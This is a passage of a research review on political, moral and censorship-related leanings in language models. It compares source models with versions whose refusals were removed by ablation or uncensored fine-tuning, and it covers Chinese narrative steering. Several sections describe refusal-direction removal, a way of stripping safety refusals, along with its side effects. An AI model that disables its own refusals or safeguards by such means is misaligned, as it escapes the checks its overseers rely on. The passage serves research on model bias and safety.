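| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning document |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pretraining of OLMo 3 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 6.28 |
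| DPO mix | Preference optimization of OLMo 3 | 4.46 |

Political documents are rarer in the post-training data, at about 2.5% against 5.4% in pretraining, but they are split much more unevenly between left and right. The measured ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be too low, because the classifiers tended to mistake left-leaning documents for neutral ones.

Ceron and colleagues then tested the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. They collected 2,160 answers per statement across its original wording, rewordings, negations and reversals. Only two of the six wordings of each statement reverse its meaning, so a model's tendency to agree regardless of content could still explain part of a weak score. The OLMo 3 base model leaned the same way as the later versions on the eight policy areas, but more weakly, and its stance was not statistically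 significant on two of them. For instance, it tended to favour social welfare and environmental protection and to oppose restrictions on migration. The Falcon 2 base model had a similar pattern. Pythia was the exception, as it tended slightly to favour restricting migration.

This is evidence that some of the lean exists before post-training. However, only one model family had every training stage available, and the base models answered less consistently than the tuned versions.

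Ceron and colleagues also report that most models' stances correlate strongly with those in their training data, at 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. The exception is Pythia, whose correlation of 0.66 with The Pile is not statistically significant. These correlations are weak evidence about which training stage is responsible, because they rest on only eight policy areas and the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model's stances would probably correlate almost as strongly with a dataset it wasn't trained on as with its own.

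*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found early pretrained models in all four quadrants of the political compass. One possible explanation it gave was that models trained on web text had absorbed more liberal attitudes than those trained on older books. Most developers now start from similar collections of web pages, so recent base models should resemble one another more.

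A lean that enters during post-training may have come from the pretraining of a different model. During preference optimization, developers often score answers with a second language model, called a reward model. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models inherit value differences from their own pretrained bases, and these differences persist across different sources and amounts of preference data.

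### Following values through post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models repeatedly during post-training, rather than only at the start and end. They started from Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and asked 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic.

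Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the dataset. Training the 3B Llama base on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, that probability hardly changed, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach political views, but each shift matched the most common stance among the dataset's examples relevant to the test questions, which were 72% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca.

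Preference optimization with two popular datasets changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in these datasets mostly differed in style, so they provided little training signal for changing the model's position. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, changed stances considerably.

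Studies of other values don't all put the change at the same stage. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), a preference for harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped at preference optimization. A sister model trained for reasoning stayed near its base through the same stages. The paper points to the preference data, which ranked chat answers for the first model and quality of reasoning for the second. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a measure of social stereotypes in the small OLMo 2 1B barely moved after supervised fine-tuning, from 0.591 to 0.599 and then to 0.594. Values seem to enter at whichever stage has examples that bear on them.

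Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly controlled the opinions in the training data. For the political part, they selected 200 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans had different majority answers. They then trained three pretrained base models on mixtures ranging from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers. On the questions covered in training, the models favored the majority side more strongly than the data did. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers gave the Democratic answer more than 70% of the time. Depending on the mixture, Llama 3.1 8B gave the Democratic answer from 0% to 99% of the time. On questions outside the training data, the models moved in the same direction but less far.

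Direct training on opinions can therefore override any lean left by pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning on an evenly balanced mixture, most of the models sided about equally with the two parties. If pretraining had produced a strong left lean that the models couldn't express until they learned to answer questions, it should have appeared at this point. But the balanced examples directly addressed contested political questions, so they may have erased a lean that milder training would have revealed.

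Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by training a base model to answer questions, using only non-political examples written by people, and then giving it a political questionnaire with half the statements reversed. A left lean in the answers would have to come from pretraining. They could also apply identical post-training to base models pretrained on text with different political mixtures, to see how much of the difference remains. None of the studies above ran either experiment on political stances.

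Recent base models probably have a weak leftward tendency, which post-training usually makes stronger and much steadier. The OLMo 3 and *Hidden Persuaders* results suggest that some of the lean exists before post-training. In the WildChat and Alpaca results, the same base model ended up with different stances depending on the examples it was trained on, which suggests that post-training does more than reveal an existing lean.

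### What a derivative inherits

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scores near the average strong Democrat on the election-study questions, so an abliterated model made from it starts from that position. If refusal ablation doesn't change opinions, the abliterated model should score about the same. Many left-leaning abliterated models on a model hub would therefore be evidence about how Meta, Alibaba and a few other companies train their assistants, rather than evidence that removing refusals moves models to the left.

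Further training can remove an inherited lean, depending on the method. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced opinions made Llama treat the parties evenly again from any starting point. DPO on balanced opinions left the model close to where it had started. Both methods used examples that directly answered political questions. An uncensored fine-tune trained mostly on role-play gets no such correction, so it would presumably keep more of its source's lean.

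Derivatives made from a pretrained base don't start with the assistant's lean, but they can pick it up from their training data. Hartford's uncensored WizardLM, for example, was made by training a pretrained base on filtered ChatGPT answers. Filtering out political answers may not be enough to keep the lean out. Liu and colleagues trained small base models on the outputs of a model with a learned value preference, and the preference carried over even though the training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

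Comparing such a derivative with the Instruct version can also be misleading. Suppose someone trains the Qwen 2.5 7B base on examples without refusals and finds the new model three points to the right of Qwen's own Instruct version. The base and Instruct versions are about that far apart in Aldahoul and colleagues' study, so the gap may exist only because the new model never went through the training that moved the Instruct version left, and removing the refusals may have had no effect.

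Pretrained bases can distort a survey of a hub in a similar way, and they are among the most downloaded models in Lin and colleagues' collection. Their scores will tend to fall near the centre and change with the wording, while assistants from the same families score well to the left. Grouping them together would make the hub look more politically varied, even if nobody had altered any model's political stance.

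## Moral and practical judgments before and after refusal is removed

If a model's opinions don't depend on its refusals, its moral judgments should stay the same after refusal ablation. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this on instruction-tuned models from three families in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Each model gave forced-choice verdicts on the same 48 moral scenarios before and after ablation, and its score was the share of correct verdicts.

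| Model | Refusals, source | Refusals, ablated | Moral accuracy, source | Moral accuracy, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60% |

These refusal rates are for harmful requests. On another set, which included borderline requests, OLMo's refusals fell from 25% to zero while its moral accuracy stayed at about 73% to 75%. Each scenario counts for about two percentage points, so OLMo's score changed by one or two scenarios and Qwen's by three. Both changes are within the range that Reblitz-Richardson got by erasing random directions of the same size.

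Llama is the exception. Removing refusal reduced its correct verdicts from 36 to 29, whereas erasing random directions left its accuracy at about 74.7%. With the edit at half strength, Llama already judged four fewer scenarios correctly, although it still refused 90% of harmful requests. The loss is therefore hard to explain as a by-product of greater willingness to answer.

A test of 48 scenarios usually misses small changes. If ablation changed 15% of a model's verdicts, some for the better and some for the worse, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a net change of about 15 points but would usually miss one of 5 points. The scenarios also have correct answers, so a high score mainly means that the model recognises widely shared moral judgments. Its views on euthanasia or gun control could change without affecting the score.

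Reblitz-Richardson ran a longer test on OLMo, with 120 items, and accuracy again barely changed (74.2% before, 75.0% after). But this version of the edit, which erased the refusal direction at a single layer while the model was running, didn't remove refusal. Of 100 harmful requests, 17 went from refused to answered and 33 went from answered to refused. The result is therefore weak evidence about abliterated models, which do stop refusing.

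### Refusal and moral judgment inside the model

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the OLMo result to how little the refusal direction overlaps with the model's representation of morality. To find that representation, Reblitz-Richardson compared the model's activations on morally loaded and neutral texts from three datasets. This gave three directions, which together span a small "moral subspace". When the refusal direction is projected onto this subspace, only a tenth of its length remains, so erasing that direction removes very little moral content.

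The moral and refusal directions also form at different times. OLMo's moral directions were almost in their final form by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training did not change them. The refusal direction forms mostly during post-training, with only a faint precursor in the pretrained base. This supports the idea that a model's moral judgments form before its refusals and can remain after refusal is removed.

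However, a small overlap between refusing and giving a moral verdict doesn't guarantee that a model's judgments will stay the same when refusal is removed. Llama's verdicts changed and OLMo's didn't, even though the overlap at the point where the model commits to a reply is smaller in Llama (a cosine of 0.08, against 0.10 in OLMo, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

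The difference may arise because the two models' refusals depend on different information. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly, and swapped parts of the model's activations between them. Swapping only the moral part moved OLMo's refusal signal 24% as far as a full swap did, but moved its moral-verdict signal 66% as far. OLMo's refusals seem to depend mostly on a narrow cue that a request is harmful. At an earlier layer, where Reblitz-Richardson could compare the two models, swapping the moral part moved the refusal and verdict signals 43% and 53% as far as a full swap in OLMo, but 85% and 79% as far in Llama. Llama's refusals apparently draw on moral content as broadly as its verdicts do, so an edit that targets refusal also damages moral judgment.

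This explanation is plausible but not settled. The main OLMo result comes from 42 pairs of requests, and the 95% interval for a direct comparison of the two signals includes zero. The models also differ in training data and developer, and either difference could matter.

### Stock calls that no model refused to make

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) used a task that drew no refusals, to separate changed opinions from a new willingness to answer. Each model played the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether a stock would go up or down. It did this for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange in each of 18 weeks, five times per case, always with the same analysts' briefs and debate transcript. A stock's weekly direction is close to a coin flip, so a steady difference between two models reflects inclination rather than skill.

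Fafuła compared two source models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, with abliterated versions by a single maker, huihui-ai. The four models made 21,600 calls in total. The changes after abliteration, with 95% intervals, were:

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of up-bets, in points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Mean stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
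| Length of self-criticism, in words | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |

For the self-criticism, each model had to write a sentence against its own decision. Both abliterated models bet on a rise more often and used fewer words of doubt than their source models, but Qwen's stated confidence went up while Gemma's went down slightly. The source Qwen model chose the shortest time horizon, one week, about 95% of the time, and the abliterated version chose it about 55% of the time.

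Both versions of each model had the same evidence, so the market's rise over most of the period can't explain the gap between them. In weeks when the market fell, the abliterated models still bet on a rise more often than their sources, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Betting on a rise more often didn't make them better investors, and none of the four models beat simply holding the stocks.

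Borderline cases can explain only part of the shift. In every model, all five repeats agreed in at least 91% of cases. Even if the source Gemma's split cases had all become unanimous bets that the stock would rise, that would explain only about 7 of the 12.2 points. The rest must come from stocks that the source model had bet against all five times. A model can therefore give the same answer on every repeat and still change it after abliteration.

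Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data, and only the predicted rise in up-bets held. The second prediction was that abliterated models would less often state a confidence of 0.45 or below, but the models almost never did so (at most 0.2% of calls), which left almost nothing to compare. With a cutoff of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data, the share of low-confidence calls in Gemma rose from 16% to 30%, the opposite of the prediction.

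The third prediction was that the self-criticism would contain fewer words of doubt. Fafuła had promised to settle the word list before the run but did so only afterwards, and so treats the result as exploratory. The result also depends on which words are counted. Words for risk and uncertainty became rarer in both families, but concessions such as "although" became more common. When both kinds are counted together, the total rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen.

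The main weakness of the experiment is that, unlike Reblitz-Richardson's, it has no random edit for comparison. Any change to the weights of that size might make a model more optimistic. The experiment also covers only two pairs of models. If abliteration pushed each family in a random direction, both would still move the predicted way a quarter of the time. The increase within each pair is well established, but two pairs are too few to show that abliteration generally makes models more optimistic. All the calls came from one task, in Polish, with one assigned role, and Fafuła accepts that the models may just have become more positive overall.

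### The faulty template

To check whether the models in each pair differed in anything besides the edit, Fafuła also compared all their weight files, configuration files and tokenizers (which split text into units), along with their chat templates, which arrange messages into the text that the models read. The Qwen pair had no other meaningful differences. Its chat templates were written differently but produced identical text, and input lengths matched in all 1,080 cases.

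The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template, which wrapped the instructions for the research director in brackets and quotation marks and turned line breaks into visible symbols. The source and abliterated models therefore received different prompts, and any difference between their answers could have come from the template. Fafuła discarded the run and repeated it with the source model's template. All the Gemma results above are from the second run.

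An earlier pilot had a different fault, which was that its two models had been quantized with different tools. Abliteration appeared to eliminate low-confidence answers in the pilot, but with clean files it made them more common in Gemma. The pilot's judgments were also much less stable. They differed across five repeats in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% in the final experiment.

When someone downloads a derivative and gives it a political questionnaire, a garbled prompt or a different compression method can change the answers even if the edit did not change the model's stances.

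### Survey questions about religion, values and minds

No published study appears to have given source models and their abliterated versions a general political test, such as the Political Compass, or a standard set of moral dilemmas. *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (Sinacola, Pachot and Petit, 2025) came fairly close, using questions from the World Values Survey to compare Llama and Mistral models with Dolphin, a series of uncensored fine-tunes. But the models had to predict how particular people had answered, given their age, religion, country and so on, so the scores don't measure the models' own stances. Dolphin did better than Llama 3 8B (64% against 60%) but worse than Mistral 7B (53% against 63%).

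The experiment closest to a value questionnaire comes from *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* by Kim, Street and colleagues (2026). They asked Llama 3 8B and two small Gemma 2 models 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, before and after removing the refusal direction. The questions covered religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. In all five areas, the removal brought the models' answers closer to those of the American public.

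Kim and colleagues give three examples, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Question | Source models | After ablation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there life after death? | −0.73 | −0.07 | +0.61 |
| Belief in God | +0.03 | +0.33 | +0.58 |
| Control over one's own life | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.54 |

Answers can become more human-like by this study's measure without becoming more human in content. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is

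$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of people who give answer $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the model's share. It becomes very large when a model almost never gives an answer that many people give. Suppose people split 60% to 40% on a question. A model that sides with the majority 99% of the time has a divergence of about 1.17, while one that flips a coin has a divergence of only 0.02. Ablation could therefore have reduced the divergence just by making the answers more random.

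Randomness might explain why the answers about life after death moved from a clear "no" to nearly the midpoint, but it can't explain why the answers in the other two examples moved away from the midpoint. At least some of the change therefore seems to be a real shift in the models' stated beliefs.

The size of the shift is unclear. In one of the paper's experiments, belief in God rose by 0.23 points on a six-point scale. The increase in the table would be about 0.75 points on the same scale if the conversion is linear. An earlier version of the work, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), used the same three models and reported an increase of 2.94 on a question from the same survey.

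The models also rated, from 0 to 10, the extent to which various things have minds. Ablation raised the average for animals from 4.04 to 5.59, closer to the 6.25 that people gave. But it also raised the averages for chatbots from 2.41 to 4.39 and for technology from 1.88 to 3.66, further from the 2.57 and 1.86 that people gave. A general tendency to give higher ratings could explain part of these increases, although ratings of human minds rose only from 7.00 to 7.57, which was not statistically significant.

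In the earlier version, the source models already gave a valid response 99.3% of the time, so these changes come from ablation replacing existing answers, not from refusals turning into answers. Kim and colleagues think this happens because safety training teaches models to deny being conscious, which affects how they treat minds in general. In Llama 3 8B, they found that the angle between the refusal direction and the direction for attributing minds to things was 100 degrees in the pretrained base and 110 degrees after instruction tuning, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. An angle of 110 degrees has a cosine of about −0.34, so erasing the refusal direction should make the model noticeably more likely to attribute minds to things.

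### Preferences on questions the source model declined

In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite idea, that refusals hide preferences the model already has. They asked ten models to pick the social group that best fitted a description, a kind of question that models often decline. With refusal suppressed, Llama 3.1 8B named liberals as the students admitted to a prestigious university 360% more often than an even split between the groups would give. This answer reflects a stereotype about students rather than a political stance, but a survey of the source model would have missed it.

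Suppressing refusal made little difference to the same model on a standard test of social bias that offers "can't be determined" as an option. It declined 69% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 73% before, and its bias scores were mostly stable. When Himelstein and colleagues removed the "can't be determined" option, the source model still declined 69% of the time, but the version with refusal suppressed declined only 37% and showed stronger biases.

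They argue that the model already had these biases, because its activations separate the answers it prefers from those it doesn't even without the intervention. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if a model always prefers the same group, its preferred and rejected answers contain different group names, and the activations could be separating only the names. Having to pick a group may also create a preference the model would not otherwise have expressed, much as forced choice does on political tests.

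### Why moral accuracy can hold while a leaning moves

Fafuła's results can be consistent with the stable moral verdicts in OLMo and Qwen, because accuracy can stay the same while a model's answers shift in one direction. Suppose that 24 of 48 scenarios describe acceptable acts and 24 describe wrong ones, and that the source model judges 18 of each correctly. It therefore approves 24 acts, of which 18 are acceptable and 6 are wrong. Suppose that after ablation it approves three more acts of each kind. It now judges 21 of the acceptable acts correctly but only 15 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is still 75%. But it approves 30 acts instead of 24, an increase of 12.5 percentage points, about the same as the rise in Gemma's up-bets.

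Even without this problem, the moral test would have missed most shifts as small as Qwen's 7.4 points on stocks, which would be three or four of the 48 scenarios. The two studies also used different models and edits. Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights at one chosen layer, while huihui-ai has not fully published its procedure. The results are therefore compatible, and the stock calls are probably the better guide to contested political questions, because those questions also have no answer key.

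In Fafuła's experiment, the source models already answered every question, yet their answers changed after abliteration. This contradicts Weidmann's view that abliteration only turns a model into an "answering machine." That view still fits OLMo's moral verdicts, though the evidence is limited to 48 scenarios.

The survey answers on religion and the preferences that Himelstein and colleagues found give some support to Hartford's idea that removing refusals releases suppressed opinions. Fafuła rejects this idea for the stock calls because the models never refused to make them and the models' confidence moved in opposite directions. The lack of refusals doesn't settle the question, because the edit may also weaken hedging, even on questions the model never refused. Both model families used fewer uncertainty words after the edit, which fits this explanation, but Gemma's lower confidence doesn't.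 None of these experiments tested the part of Hartford's prediction most relevant to this report, that the released opinions would be less liberal.

Random damage is a poor explanation for the change in Llama's moral verdicts, because erasing random directions had almost no effect on them. It also fits badly with Kim and colleagues' results, in which all three models moved the same way on nearly every measure. It is harder to rule out for the stock calls, because that experiment didn't test random directions. Overall, the evidence favours side effects specific to the refusal direction, which differ between model families depending on what else that direction encodes.

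An abliterated model's political score could therefore differ from its source's by several points even on questions that both answer. If the edit changed 15% of the answers, the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test could reliably detect only a net shift of about 13 points or more. Each statement would also need a reversed version, to distinguish a change of stance from a greater tendency to agree. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested two pairs of models on statements about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. It found a real change of stance in one pair but mainly more agreement with both sides in the other.

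## Chinese political topics: what stays when the refusals go

As Ko notes, Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. An open-weight model from a Chinese developer may therefore refuse a question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, answer it factually, or repeat the government's account. Giving the government's account instead of refusing is called narrative steering. Researchers can study it more easily than most political leanings because they know which topics are sensitive and can check many answers against the historical record. If a model still gives the government's account after someone removes its refusals, refusing and taking a position are at least partly separate behaviors.

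### Fewer refusals, more steering

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested nine open-weight models from five labs, four of them Chinese and the fifth Microsoft. The 32 English prompts covered eight topics, in wording that ranged from neutral to provocative. Each topic had a Western parallel, such as the shooting of students at Kent State University for Tiananmen and the internment of Japanese Americans for Xinjiang. Frank also asked the more provocative questions in Chinese, using another 16 prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 (neutral and factual) to 5 (government talking points that deny established facts), and refusals were counted separately.

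All nine models scored about 1 on the Western parallels. On the Chinese-language prompts, the results for Alibaba's Qwen family were:

| Model | Released | Refusals | Mean steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 6% | 4.33 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

A benchmark that counts only refusals would rate the newest models as the least censored, although they had the highest steering scores. This trend is tentative, though, because refusals rose before they fell, the 25% is only four answers out of 16, and steering was already high in the oldest model. Other Chinese models varied widely. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 scored 3.75, but its GLM-4 scored 1.08, lower than Microsoft's Phi-4-mini at 1.83.

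The automated judge probably overestimates steering. In a related task with 96 answers, Gemini labelled 43 as evasive in the Chinese government's favour. A human rater agreed on only 14 and considered most of the others incomplete but not evasive. The scores still seem usable for ranking the models. Human readers of Chinese-language answers from four of the models found official framing in 94% of Qwen 2.5's, 78% of DeepSeek's, 9% of Phi's and none of GLM-4's, which matches the order of the steering scores. Nobody has checked Qwen 3.5's perfect scores against human ratings.

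Frank also screened 46 models from 28 labs, 38 of which gave usable data, to measure how much more often each censored Chinese topics than the Western parallels. With eight prompts per condition, where a single changed answer moves the result by 12.5 percentage points, the effect seemed widespread. With 32, most of it disappeared. The gap for Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell from 88 points to 9, and the gap for one version of DeepSeek V3 fell from 75 to −3. Baidu's ERNIE rose from −50 to 74.

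In the larger test, only four models had gaps above 20 points: ERNIE, Qwen 3 8B, Amazon's Nova and a model from Meituan. Another 29 had gaps within 10 points of zero, including the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models.

DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, also gives stock answers more often than it refuses. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, after discarding any that three other models classified as unsafe. R1 refused 2.7% of the collected prompts and answered the rest with stock statements favourable to China. In both cases it skipped the reasoning it normally writes before an answer.

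Refusals are also a poor guide to a model's opinions because they may depend on what a request would help people do, not just the view it expresses. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on identical political requests set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models refused more often when the setting was China. Their refusals depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government. They refused some requests to organise peaceful rallies in support of the government, and those refusals clearly don't express opposition to it. When models didn't comply, they deflected more and refused outright less in Chinese.

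### Are censorship and safety refusals separate inside the model?

Refusal ablation normally targets a direction found by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. To see whether this direction also controls political censorship, Frank estimated a second direction by comparing prompts on sensitive Chinese topics with matched controls. The two directions were almost unrelated in models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft, with cosine similarities of about 0.05, but closely aligned in the early layers of GLM-4, at 0.93.

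Erasing the safety direction leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the political direction's length, where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.05, 99.9% of the length remains, so an abliterated model should keep nearly all of its political signal. If the cosine is 0.93, only 37% remains, and an edit meant to remove safety refusals could also remove much of the political censorship.

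The contrast between the labs is less certain than it looks from these numbers. When Frank defined GLM-4's political direction with a broader set of prompts, the early cosine fell from 0.93 to 0.16, which would leave about 99% of the length. Microsoft's model also had little official narrative to preserve.

A small overlap doesn't guarantee that the behaviors are independent either, as Llama's moral verdicts showed. Frank reports that erasing the safety direction in Qwen 3 8B removed political censorship despite the low cosine. But of 48 answers that model gave with the safety direction suppressed at various strengths, 35% were still refusals, 23% were evasive and none was fully accurate.

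Frank also suppressed the political direction itself in four models. Three of them, GLM-4, DeepSeek and Phi, gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers and never substituted a wrong event. However, 15 of their 32 answers were already accurate before the edit, compared with 17 afterwards, and evasive answers fell only from six to four. The edit did little harm to these three models, but these small changes are weak evidence that it released suppressed facts.

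The same kind of edit made Qwen 3 8B give false accounts of events. The model substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen, and only about 1% of its 96 answers were accurate. Frank concludes that Qwen's political signal is entangled with its factual knowledge of the events. Part of the damage could also come from the strength of the edit, which subtracted at least twice the political component and so reversed it instead of removing it. Suppressing the safety direction in the same model did not make it name wrong events.

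There is better evidence that Qwen models have learned facts they don't normally give. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, wrote 90 questions on topics such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and compared the answers with more than 1,500 verified facts. Over ten attempts per question, the small Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The training data contained nothing about the sensitive topics, so the model must have learned the additional facts earlier.

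Casademunt and colleagues also tried ready-made abliterated copies, but abliteration was not among their three most reliable methods. Those were honesty training, filling the prompt with earlier factual answers, and having the model continue plain text instead of replying in a chat. No method eliminated false answers. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that the models sometimes answered falsely and sometimes truthfully, and they expected abliteration to do much better on questions that the models always refused. This makes sense because abliteration removes refusals, but there is no particular reason for it to correct false answers.

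### Taiwan and 1989, before and after abliteration

Ko's experiment is the most direct test of whether official positions remain. It compares Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, each with one abliterated version. The models judged 22 pairs of statements in English and in both Chinese scripts, the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and the Simplified characters used in mainland China. One statement in each pair agreed with Taiwan's position or the documented record of 1989, and the other with Beijing's position. The score for a pair is

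$$d = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Taiwan's side or the record}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Beijing's side})$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and a model that says yes to everything scores zero. The average scores before and after abliteration were:

| Model and topic | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Taiwan | −0.07 → 0.20 | −0.36 → −0.15 | −0.15 → 0.20 |
| Qwen, 1989 | 0.09 → 0.52 | −0.01 → 0.42 | 0.06 → 0.67 |
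| Nemotron, Taiwan | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.11 | 0.57 → 0.62 |
| Nemotron, 1989 | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.43 → 0.49 |

Qwen moved substantially away from Beijing's position. On open questions about 1989, its refusals fell from 23 of 27 answers to none. The source model also almost always answered yes-or-no questions, so the shift in the scores can't simply reflect refusals turning into answers.

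Much of the official account remained after the refusals were removed. The abliterated Qwen's probability of agreeing that "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China" was still 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. The statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China appeared in 115 of its 243 open answers, down from 166. It also continued to use official names for the events of 1989, such as "political turmoil", without attributing them.

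Nemotron had refused only one of 243 open questions, so the edit had few refusals to remove. Afterwards, it answered yes more often to statements on both sides. In Traditional Chinese, the probability that it called Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and the probability that it called Taiwan part of the People's Republic rose from 0.42 to 0.60. These paired statements showed that abliteration had not exposed a hidden pro-Beijing opinion. It had appeared to in a pilot study, where Ko asked each question once and saw only the second increase.

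These results call for caution, partly because the experiment covers only one abliterated version per family, all compressed to about 2 bits per parameter. Ko, who chose which statements counted as Taiwan's side, is also a member of Taiwan's parliament. Calling the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" instead of "Taiwan" raised every model's score by 0.10 to 0.33, more than abliteration changed Nemotron's. The choice and wording of statements affect how pro-Beijing a model looks more than they affect the comparison with its source, since both versions received the same statements.

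### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer censored questions factually and called the result R1-1776. It identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Naseh and colleagues tested R1-1776 on their 10,030 prompts and found no censored answers, although one compressed copy began refusing again.

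They then compared its answers with those of the original R1, which they had induced to reason before answering. With that change alone, the original gave uncensored answers to 97.86% of the prompts. On a sample of 600 prompts, GPT-4.1 judged the original R1's answer more factually accurate in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. In one example, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in 1989 and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08, but GPT-4.1 judged both claims false.

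With 600 comparisons, a 58% preference is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show how many errors either model made. Both answers could be largely correct, and no human checked the verdicts. GPT-4.1 also found the original's answers closer to those of another OpenAI model in 70% of cases. Naseh and colleagues treat this as a sign that R1-1776 may be biased, but the test doesn't show in which direction the answers differed. The error about Qin exaggerates his role as a dissident, so the retraining may have made R1-1776 favour stories critical of the government, but one example isn't enough to establish that.

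Censorship can also disappear when nobody is trying to remove it. DeepSeek made six small models by distillation, training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. According to Naseh and colleagues, these models censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. The DeepSeek model Frank tested was also one of these six, yet 78% of its Chinese-language answers had official framing. The two results are compatible because Naseh and colleagues asked in English and mostly looked for stock answers given without reasoning, so they could have missed answers that gave reasons for the official position.

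In the Hugging Face post *Confused about uncensoring scope*, the user Thynix describes asking a 32-billion-parameter abliterated DeepSeek-R1 about the Chinese government's human rights record. The reasoning section was empty, and the model gave one of these stock answers, praising the government's "people-oriented approach". This is one anecdote, with no comparison to the source model, but it shows that removing the refusal direction hadn't eliminated every official script.

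A model can learn such scripts from a few examples. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, the Qwen model trained on it gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. An official position could therefore easily pass through a filter that removes only refusals.

### Censorship absorbed from training text

A model can also pick up an official position without anyone training it to censor. Censors remove some opinions from the internet and governments add others, so a model trained on internet text gets a distorted sample. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt call the effect of such text on a model "censorship bias". They asked seven Western models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, about more than a thousand sensitive subjects. They wrote each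 prompt in both Simplified and Traditional characters, with the same words and grammar.

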